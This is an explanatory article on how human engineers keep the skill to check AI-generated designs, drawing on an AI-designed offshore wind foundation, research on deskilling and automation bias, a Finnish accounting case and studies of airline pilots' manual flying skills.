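# Keeping human engineers competent enough to verify AI-generated designs

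## What does it take to check a design made by AI?

Design checking means finding faults in a design before anyone builds it. Traditionally, one engineer draws up the design and another checks it. AI systems now produce chip layouts, compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run), structural calculations and mechanical parts, and engineers still have to approve the results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI does and does not outperform people, concludes that the human contribution should move toward specification, verification and oversight. All of this work depends on checking skill, a person's ability to find faults in a design they did not make. Engineers who leave the designing to a machine may slowly lose that skill or never acquire it.

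An AI system called The AI Engineer designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine, and its developers sent the drawings and calculations to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. The system, which Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, uses a language model to run structural and wave simulation software and reworks the design whenever a simulation shows that it breaks a limit. Its design needed 8.1% less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, a foundation of the same rating that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years.

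An expert panel at the society then reviewed the design for approval and sent back three rounds of questions, first on the design rationale and basic stability, then on strength and fatigue life, and finally on the moorings and the platform's behaviour in extreme seas. After those exchanges and some refinement of the design, the society issued an Approval in Principle, which certifies that a concept meets the relevant rules and can go forward to detailed design. The design would still need sign-off, the final checks and approval required before it is built. Yu and colleagues leave detailed design, construction, wave-tank tests and a full-scale prototype entirely to people, and they hold that the engineer who submits such a design stays accountable for it.

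The system that designed the foundation also included a scoring program, which gave the design 91 against a pass mark of 85. Yu and colleagues treat the society's certificate as proof that this program predicts the judgement of human certifiers. One certificate is weak evidence for that. The society saw only the top-scoring candidate, so nobody learned whether the program would also give high marks to a design that the panel would have rejected. The panel could not rely on the score, so it had to know enough about floating structures to ask its own questions.

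### Meeting the requirements and having the right ones

Engineers divide those questions into two kinds. Verification checks whether a design meets the requirements in its specification, the written statement of what the design must do. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements. The wind foundation's requirements include a limit on stress under the worst load and a fatigue life of 25 years with a safety factor of three.

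Validation is finding out whether the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. NASA mostly validates the finished product by trying it under realistic conditions, while Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) also use the word for checking whether the requirements themselves represent what the customer needs. Checking the requirements matters more once a machine does the designing, because the machine optimises for whatever someone wrote down.

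A small aluminium bracket shows the difference. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, used commercial AI software to design one for a NASA balloon telescope. The engineer specified the bolt positions, the space the part had to keep clear, a target mass of 0.2 kg, a lowest vibration frequency above 100 hertz and a shock load of ten times gravity from the parachute. The software then generated the shape. If the real shock load were fifteen times gravity, the bracket could pass every verification test and still snap, and only someone who knew about parachutes would foresee the failure.

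### Five ways to check

The easiest check is to run a program that tests the design against coded criteria and reports a pass or a fail. The strictest check of this kind is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Running such tests takes little knowledge, but interpreting the results takes a good deal, because a pass covers only the requirements that somebody coded, in a model that somebody chose. In *Automation of the design process*, a paper on computerised structural design, Gardner observes that known errors more often come from correct computation of an inappropriate model than from faulty software. His example is the arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut, that collapsed under snow in 1978. The computer analysis treated a strut as braced when it was not, and the real strut had 9% of the capacity that the design assumed. A fail also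 needs interpreting, and NASA's *Product Verification* tells engineers to stop at any discrepancy and establish whether the product or the test is at fault.

An engineer can also estimate the answer by a simpler method and compare the two. Hanson (2006), in *Quick Methods for Finding Errors*, interviewed 35 structural engineers about mistakes they had caught and drew up ten quick checks. One is the rule of thumb that a steel beam's depth in inches should be roughly half its span in feet. If the software returns a 10-inch beam for a 40-foot span, where the rule gives 20 inches, either the beam is unusual or someone has entered a wrong load. Of the 87 examples Hanson collected, engineers found 23 through a comparison of this general kind, such as checking computer output against a hand calculation, 22 through previous experience, and seven through rules of thumb.

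The method works only if the engineer forms an expectation before looking at the answer and knows how far off the crude estimate can be. Some of its checks are also more useful than others for AI designs. A rule drawn from ordinary beams helps little with a bracket shaped like a piece of bone. Other items on Hanson's list apply to any shape, such as the rules that the upward forces at the supports must add up to the weight of the building and the sideways forces at the base must equal the wind load.

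Having someone else redo the work takes more effort. In the full version, a second engineer designs from the same specification without seeing the first design. British highway practice is slightly less demanding. Under National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), since superseded by a newer edition, a team from a separate organisation checks structures in the highest category. That team builds its own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, though the two may compare results as they go. The checker needs nearly everything the designer needs, plus the judgement to tell whether a difference between two answers is a fault or an ordinary result of using different methods. Both work from the same agreed design criteria, so both can miss a wrong criterion unless the checker challenges it.

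Checking a design also means checking the reasoning behind it. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes an attempt to plan a particle detector with an AI system, in which the AI presented an analysis, a physicist criticized its weak points and the AI revised it. The physicist caught flawed reasoning and poor choices of technology, but inconsistent numbers and unsupported quantitative claims went unnoticed until later editing. Reviewers need to know which alternatives an argument left out, and they need the patience to check its arithmetic, which a fluent explanation tends to discourage. Records make an argument easier to check. The developers of the wind foundation, for example, could trace each of the panel's questions to the computation that had produced the disputed figure.

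Finally, someone can build the design and test it. McClelland had versions of the bracket machined and 3D printed. On a vibration table, the lowest frequency came within 3% of the computer's prediction. But the parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above those predicted, and the machined part was stronger than the printed ones, the reverse of what the analysis had predicted. McClelland suspects that the analysis relied too heavily on the stress at a single worst point and that the suppliers' data for the printed metals were less accurate. The errors all happened to be on the safe side. An engineer who recorded only that the bracket survived would have missed how inaccurate the strength model was, and the next part might be weaker than predicted. So the tester has to know which loads to apply, what the model predicted, and how large a disagreement should cause alarm.

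### Different ways for a checker to fail

Imagine that three engineers each approve the same faulty bracket. The first is a veteran who could have spotted the fault ten years ago but has since lost the skill. The second, a recent graduate, never learned to spot it, because AI did the exercises that earlier graduates learned from. The third has the skill and noticed an odd stress figure, but she approved the bracket because the software had passed it.

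The veteran's case is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use. The graduate's is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The colleague showed automation bias when she accepted a machine's output despite available evidence that it was wrong. Medical educators have used these terms more than engineers have. *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, a Medical Brief news report on a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, adds the "mis-skilled" trainee, who learns the AI's errors as if they were correct.

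On the day of the approval, the three look identical. An employer could try to tell them apart by measuring unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off. Each would check a design containing a seeded fault, an error placed there on purpose to test or train the people who check it. The veteran and the graduate would probably both miss it, while the colleague, with no AI verdict to defer to, might well find it. That result would distinguish automation bias from a lack of skill, but only an earlier score could distinguish the veteran, who used to pass, from the graduate.

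Evidence of deskilling therefore has to include a before and an after, and also some idea of what would have happened without the AI, since skills drift for other reasons. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) puts this as a formula. Let A be the quality of people's unaided decisions at time t after they have worked with an algorithm, and let B be the quality those same people would have reached by then had they never used it. The skilling effect is

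λₜ = A − B,

and a negative value suggests deskilling. Nobody can observe B directly, so a study needs a comparison group. How well people perform while the algorithm is running is a separate quantity, and it can rise while λₜ falls. For beginners a negative λₜ could equally mean never-skilling, which is why the starting level matters.

Never-skilling is the harder of the two to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, reports no direct evidence of it yet in clinical trainees, and conjectures that it goes unnoticed because a skill that never developed cannot decline. Engineering has the same problem. Teachers and employers used to judge competence by the finished work, but *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) argues that where students may use AI, the quality of the final product is no longer enough to show their ability.

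*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people who had asked an AI for help did worse once the help was gone than people who hadn't asked. The AI may not account for the whole gap, since people who find puzzles hard may also ask for more help. Solving a puzzle also differs from finding the mistake in somebody else's solution, so an engineer could get worse at drawing brackets and remain good at checking them, or the reverse.

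### How many faults get through

The number of faulty designs that get through depends partly on how well engineers check them. If an AI system produces 1,000 designs, of which 50 are faulty, and automatic tests catch 45, five faulty designs reach the engineer. An engineer who detects 60% of faulty designs lets two of the five through, while one who detects 20% lets four through. If a better AI system makes only 10 faulty designs in 1,000 and the tests still catch nine in ten, one faulty design reaches the engineer.

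| | 50 faulty designs | 10 faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by automatic tests | 45 | 9 |
| Reaching the engineer | 5 | 1 |
| Let through at a 60% catch rate | 2 | 0.4 |
| Let through at a 20% catch rate | 4 | 0.8 |

In general, if F designs are faulty, the tests catch a share *a* of them, and the engineer catches a share *c* of the rest, then an average of F × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) faulty designs get through. The weaker engineer lets through twice as many as the stronger one with either AI, but the gap between them shrinks from two designs with the old AI to 0.4 with the better one. The weaker engineer with the better AI also lets through fewer than the stronger engineer with the old one.

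The calculations assume that each engineer has a fixed catch rate, but *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) gives good reason to doubt this. In the study, 54 practising engineers tuned a catapult using a computer simulation, without being told that it had the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms swapped. Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time, and 14 of those 27 identified the mistake. The other half followed a standard statistical plan that changes several settings between runs, and one of those 27 identified it. Knowledge of the physics helped, but an engineer would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above the mean to make up for the added difficulty of the statistical plan.

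When one thing changes at a time, an engineer can predict which way the result should move and be surprised when it goes the other way, but hardly anyone can do this with four changes at once. The engineers worked alone on a toy problem, without AI. But someone checking a finished AI design that differs from the last one in dozens of ways may be in much the same position as the group in which only one engineer in 27 noticed anything.

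The sums also assume that all faults are equally hard to find. *Human error in structural reliability IV* studied practising engineers checking wind-load calculations that contained seeded faults. It compared their success with the size of each error and the time they spent, and judged existing models of checking too simplistic. The assumption of equal difficulty looks weakest when AI improves. Suppose a quick load estimate would expose three of the five faults that survive the tests, and only a wave-tank test would expose the other two. An engineer who makes the estimate catches three, or 60%. If better AI then eliminates the easy faults and leaves one of the hard ones, the same engineer catches nothing, and one faulty design escapes, compared with 0.4 in the table. The engineer's skill has not changed, so a falling catch rate on the job cannot by itself prove deskilling. Checks with seeded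 faults of known difficulty can help show whether skill has declined.

A second check catches many more faults if it is independent. If two engineers each catch 60% of faulty designs and their misses are unrelated, they would let through an average of 0.8 of the original five faulty designs, compared with two for one engineer. *Error control in member design* reports a similar result from simulations of a steel roof beam, in which two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. But the second check may add nothing if both engineers trust the same wrong model. Repeated checks against the specification also won't find a fault in the specification itself, which could spoil all 1,000 designs even if none were counted as faulty.

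Working with the AI may also change the share of faulty designs an engineer catches. Suppose that share falls from 60% to 20% over years of approving designs that were nearly always sound. The share the engineer misses then doubles, from 40% to 80%, so the AI has to produce half as many faulty designs to keep the number missed from rising. A drop from 50 faulty designs to 10 is more than enough. With a drop from 50 to 30, the engineer misses 24 on average, compared with 20 before the AI improved.

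## Why might reliance on automation weaken the people who check it?

The standard argument that automation weakens the people who oversee it comes from process plants, where computers took over routine control from operators. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Operators used to prepare for these hard cases by handling the easy ones, which the machine now handles.

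When a plant has to change its level of output, an experienced operator gets there with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner again. Operators also take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on years of manual control, but their successors would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

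Bainbridge also doubted that people could check the machine properly, and called checking it an impossible task. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it isn't clear what the operator should judge by.

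Checking an engineering design is often possible. Checkers rarely have to act within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time. An engineer can spend a week checking work that a computer did in a second. She can also use an easier method than the designer's, such as one of Hanson's quick checks.

The argument about lost practice carries over better. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and found Bainbridge's ironies still present. But this kind of argument doesn't show how much skill people lose, or which skills. Several mechanisms could cause the loss, and not all of them affect checking.

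### Forgetting through disuse

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues statistically pooled studies from 53 articles to compare people's performance on a task at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their results in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the original scores.

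| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

In these figures, people appear to lose more after two weeks than after two months. Forgetting alone can't explain that, but each row pools different studies, and some tasks are easier to forget than others. Only three results cover gaps of more than a year, and Tatel elsewhere gives the loss for them as 1.40. Across all the results, longer gaps went with larger losses, with a correlation of −0.51 between gap length and change in performance.

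Performance also fell more on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and more where researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than where they scored speed (0.33). Missing a fault is a failure of accuracy, so these results suggest that engineers who are out of practice may miss more faults as well as work more slowly.

Still, the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which is very different from understanding why a beam bends. Wang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training relevant to organisations and found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss did not clearly increase with the length of the gap.

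A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Checking a stress calculation involves little movement, so an employer can't use these numbers to decide how often engineers need retraining. Tatel also warns that people trade speed against accuracy. An out-of-practice engineer with plenty of time might stay accurate by working slowly.

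Arthur and colleagues included only studies in which people stopped practising for a time. An engineer who approves AI designs every day still practises reading drawings and stress plots, but she no longer sizes the beam or builds the model herself. Disuse therefore threatens her design skill first. It affects her checking when a check requires some design work, such as estimating a beam depth to compare with the software's answer.

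Lost skills can also come back fairly quickly. Tatel describes early experimenters who learned to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. One tested his typing again after 25 years and after 50. Similarly, a veteran engineer may relearn how to size a beam faster than a graduate could learn it for the first time.

### Learning less from a finished answer

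People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Retrieval practice, or recalling something from memory instead of looking it up again, also strengthens later recall. A graduate engineer who works out a beam's depth gets both benefits because he has to remember the method and produce the number, but he misses both if he reads the depth off an AI's drawing.

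Bainbridge had a similar worry about control-room displays. She cited Craik's memory research, which suggests that people remember data better the more they have thought about its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about what it showed.

Much of the laboratory work on these effects tests memory for words and short texts, which is much easier than spotting a wrong load. A randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic is closer to engineering. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that software engineers who did a coding task with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. One quiz after one task can't show the effect of years of such work, but checkers need to be able to diagnose errors,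 so their employers should worry about this weakness.

If beginners learn less because they rely on automation, their ability to check designs could suffer as much as their ability to produce them. A beginner who never learned how loads travel through a frame has nothing to compare with the AI's answer. But beginners may not need to design frames to learn this. They could predict how a finished frame will deflect, then run the analysis and find out the reasons for any errors. Like designing, this requires them to produce an answer themselves.

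### Trusting a machine that is nearly always right

An engineer can also keep all their skills but stop using them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and others to describe complacency, which means assuming that all is well without knowing the actual state of things. Complacency differs slightly from automation bias because a complacent engineer may never look for evidence that the machine is wrong.

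Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A signed checklist could fail in the same way. Some operators don't settle into watching, though. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

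Complacency immediately reduces the share of faults that engineers catch, even before they lose any skill. A complacent engineer might well find a fault if her employer told her that a particular design contained one. Over the years, however, she can lose that skill through disuse, because she misses practice when she skips checks.

### Missing faults because they are rare

Even people who are looking for faults may miss them because faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people did an artificial version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and real security officers show the same effect.

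One explanation is that people who rarely find anything get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Another is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

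Faulty AI designs could easily be this rare. In the earlier example, they made up five of the 955 designs that reached the engineer, or about 0.5%. The rate is similar in North American breast screening, at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The better AI in the example would leave one faulty design among 991.

When faults become rarer, people can miss fewer of them in total even if they catch a smaller share. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if 500 images contained a target, but only three if ten images did.

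Someone searching an image can stop whenever she likes, but an engineer checking a design with a fixed set of calculations has to finish them whether or not she expects a fault. The rarity of faults therefore probably matters most when an engineer looks over a drawing or skims a report, and least when she works out a number and compares it with the software's.

The searchers could still recognise a target. Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these bursts also led to more false alarms.

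This makes tests with seeded faults harder to interpret. An engineer who knows that half of the test designs contain a fault may do much better than she would in her ordinary work, where perhaps one design in 200 has a fault.

### Accountants who lost their software

Employers seldom take reliable software away from their staff, so it is hard to see what the staff would do without it. In 2015 a Finnish IT and accounting company replaced a program that its accountants had used to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of assets such as buildings and machinery. In Finland, the accounts and the tax return treat depreciation differently, and mismatches that build up over several years are hard to trace. The old program handled these differences and produced completed tax reports. The new one, a general accounting system, left the accountants to do much of the work in spreadsheets.

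Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed the staff for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). One accountant had lost skills she needed for the work. Another had not done this work before the program arrived, so had never learned to do it by hand. Scientific American's summary, that the accountants had forgotten several routine tasks, therefore combines a case of deskilling with one of never-skilling.

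The accountants' ignorance also affected their checking. The old program had allocated certain depreciation differences automatically. They didn't know this, so they couldn't ask for the function in the new system, and the company left it out as a luxury. Nobody made the allocations for two years, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheets didn't match. In engineering, the equivalent might be a load case that one AI system always includes and the next one leaves out.

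The 2023 paper, which draws on more interviews at the company, traces this to complacency, which led the accountants to use their skills less and learn less. The program seemed never to make mistakes, so they submitted its reports to the tax agency without examining them, even though they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency asked questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested replies. The accountants rarely opened the built-in explanations, and one stopped paying attention during training on tax law because the program would apply the new rules anyway.

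The accountants later recovered much of the skill by working backwards from old reports, studying the regulations and attending compulsory courses.

This evidence is suggestive but far from strong. In the 2018 study, only three interviewees had used both systems. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the company adopted the program, and the researchers had no similar company for comparison. The two papers are also inconsistent about how long the company had used the program, with one giving more than ten years and the other seven. Because the program was so reliable, the case can't show how many errors the accountants would have missed if the program had made any.

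### Does a checker have to be a designer?

Much of the worry about deskilling rests on the assumption that people can judge only what they could have made. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) imagine a trainee surgeon who becomes highly proficient at verifying an AI's treatment plans without learning how to produce one. They consider this a serious gap in the trainee's competence, but their editorial has no data on whether such a trainee would approve more bad plans.

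People can check some kinds of work without being able to do it themselves. Someone who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. A technician with a vibration table can show that a bracket's lowest natural frequency is below the required 100 hertz without knowing how to design a bracket. These checks work because somebody has already stated the requirements a good answer must meet.

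Other checks, such as redoing the work independently, use design skills. An engineer who challenges the reasoning behind a design could have learned the alternatives by making similar design choices herself, though perhaps also by studying the choices of others.

Bainbridge cites work by Duncan and Shepherd on fault-finding in process plants to argue that trainees can learn to detect some kinds of fault from simple pictures of a control panel, without running the plant. But she also cites Duncan's later work to argue that practice in recognising faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, or for choosing what to do about them.

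Engineers might learn to catch mixed-up units or missing loads by studying a collection of faulty designs. But a new AI system may make mistakes that aren't in the collection, and engineers can catch those only if they understand how the structure works.

An experiment could test whether designing is the best way to gain that understanding. One group of trainees would design brackets while another spent the same number of hours finding faults in finished ones. Both groups would then look for planted faults, including kinds neither had seen. AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on it, though psychologists and engineers mostly publish elsewhere.

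Even if designing turns out to be the best way to learn to judge designs, engineers may not have to keep designing throughout their careers. Regular, serious checking might be enough to maintain what they learned. The case of the accountant who lost her skills doesn't show whether it is, because she had stopped both doing the calculations and checking them.

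## Did automation erode pilots' flying skills?

Airline pilots spend most of a flight watching automatic systems fly the aircraft, but they also check those systems' work. Airlines expect the crew to confirm the flight computer's starting point for the descent with a rough calculation of their own. When the aircraft turns onto a new course, the crew should compare that course with the chart. Pilots' experience therefore offers some evidence on whether checking a machine's work is enough to maintain a skill, a question the accountants' case could not settle.

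The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director shows the pilot which control movements would keep the aircraft on its path, and the flight management computer stores the route and follows it. Pilots say they are flying on raw data when they switch off both the autopilot and the flight director and steer by the basic instruments.

### What Boeing 747 pilots could still do

Psychologists studied forgetting among pilots long before airliners flew themselves. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots still handled the controls well but had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising abnormal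 situations.

Casner and colleagues tested whether automation also erodes the skills of pilots who never stop flying. In a NASA simulator, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They flew sometimes with the autopilot, sometimes by hand with the flight director's steering cues, and sometimes on raw data, without those cues.

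The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During raw-data arrivals, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times in 48. They controlled speed less well, especially in the missed approach, where they were more than 10 knots off in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition and two of 32 in the other. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised on raw data, so these skills seem to last fairly well without much use.

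The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it. But seven missed the point for abandoning the landing, by two nautical miles or more, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The others remembered how to work the equipment, but they didn't keep checking the chart to see where they were and what came next.

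In the last part of the experiment, which was the closest to design checking, Casner and colleagues silenced the system that normally announces instrument faults and then introduced three faults.

| Pilots, out of 16, who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
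| Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed something odd, but about a third made no visible attempt to compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who didn't compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. An engineer who notices a strange stress figure but doesn't run a second calculation makes the same kind of omission.

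It is less clear that automation caused these errors, because nobody had tested the 16 pilots earlier in their careers and the experiment had no group from less automated aircraft. Pilots in 1975 may also have missed the same point by two miles. Comparing manual and mental skills isn't entirely fair either, because airline pilots still handle the controls at takeoff and landing, while none of these pilots had kept practicing beacon navigation. Still, the result agrees with the 1971 experiment and with the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

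About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were wandering 20% of the time with the flight management computer running and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow the computer's work and lose them if they just let it run. If so, an engineer who checks AI-generated designs seriously may be fairly safe from losing skill. But some people may be less attentive than others, and an inattentive pilot would make more errors in the experiment even if he had lost no skill.

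### Recent practice and precision

Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, whereas Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009) measured how precisely pilots fly. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator, immediately after their annual licence check. They flew an approach and a missed approach in a crosswind with one engine dead and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 78% as meeting the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but noticeably weaker.

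Ebbatson found no link between pilots' total flying hours and their performance, but he did find one with the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month, which ranged from none to ten. Pilots who had flown more of them held a steadier airspeed on the approach, with a correlation of −0.44 between recent manual approaches and variation in speed. Long experience of older, less automated airliners affected how pilots moved the controls, but not how closely the aircraft kept to its path and speed.

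Ebbatson found that 12 of 74 measures of performance were significantly related to recent practice. Chance would produce about four, so the effect is probably real, though any one of the 12 could be a fluke. A more serious problem is that pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who do it well may do it more.

Rosters leave pilots less choice about how often they land. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) therefore compared 126 short-haul and long-haul pilots from one European airline, which picked them at random.

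| Group | Pilots | Average total hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud after the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Long-haul pilots had more total hours than short-haul pilots of the same rank, but as a group they strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted how precisely pilots flew better than total hours or time since flight school did.

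The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. In a second analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, accept that this could distort the comparison, though Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. They also found that, on the vertical path, the short-haul pilots were more likely to keep correcting small errors, while the long-haul pilots more often left a steady error uncorrected. The researchers had asked everyone to be as accurate as possible, so the long-haul pilots may have lost a habit of correcting errors as well as some manual skill.

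Long-haul pilots make few landings because their flights are long. The comparison therefore measures the effect of little practice, of which automation is only one cause. In 1995, Veillette examined automation more directly by comparing pilots of conventional and automated flight decks. According to Friedrich (2021), the two groups differed significantly in manual control, especially in abnormal operations.

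These results conflict with Casner's less than they first appear to, because a pilot can fly an approach less smoothly than she used to and still stay well within 300 feet and 10 knots. Hand-flying skills seem to get rusty, but not dangerously so in most conditions, and a month or so of regular practice is associated with less decline. Pilots had more trouble with the mental skills, but the evidence for that in working airline pilots comes mainly from 16 people.

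### What Air France 447 demanded

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to take over while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes what happened in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The pilots needed to hold a sensible pitch and thrust, recognise that they had lost their airspeed readings and apply the procedure for that failure. Within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, one copilot said that they had lost the speeds. The copilot at the controls had already begun to pull the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. His colleague noticed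 the climb and asked him several times to descend, but he corrected too little. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls raised it. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it.

Haslbeck and colleagues list the accident among those that revealed poor manual flying skills caused by a lack of recent practice and training. The BEA's findings support the lack of training better than the lack of recent practice. Neither copilot had trained in recovering from a stall by hand at high altitude. They could not lose a skill they were never taught, so the case is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

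Their ordinary hand-flying may have been rusty too. The copilot at the controls had made one landing in the previous 30 days. But no one had a record of how either man would have handled such a failure five years earlier.

The cockpit instruments also misled the crew. Whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the stall warning, and the warning stopped. When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The BEA thinks the flight director may also have made the crew think their inputs were right.

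A single accident can show that a licensed crew with thousands of hours could fail in this way, but not how often crews would fail or whether earlier generations would have done better. The BEA found that crews in other incidents had repeatedly not applied the lost-airspeed procedure. In the simulator, 15 of Casner's 16 pilots followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off, although 15 of the 16 eventually worked out what was wrong. So the weakness probably extended well beyond the two copilots, but this evidence doesn't show that it was growing.

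### How aviation responded

Rules on recent flying experience predate the modern worry about automation. According to Casner and colleagues, a US pilot may still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. The stricter limit fits the finding that mental skills fade faster. Even so, the pilots in the 1971 experiment had already got worse after a gap of only four months.

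Pilots can also satisfy a rule of this kind without practicing the skills they may need in an emergency. The more experienced of the two Air France copilots had not landed an A330 since early March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. The flight met the requirement but gave him no practice at handling a stall at 38,000 feet.

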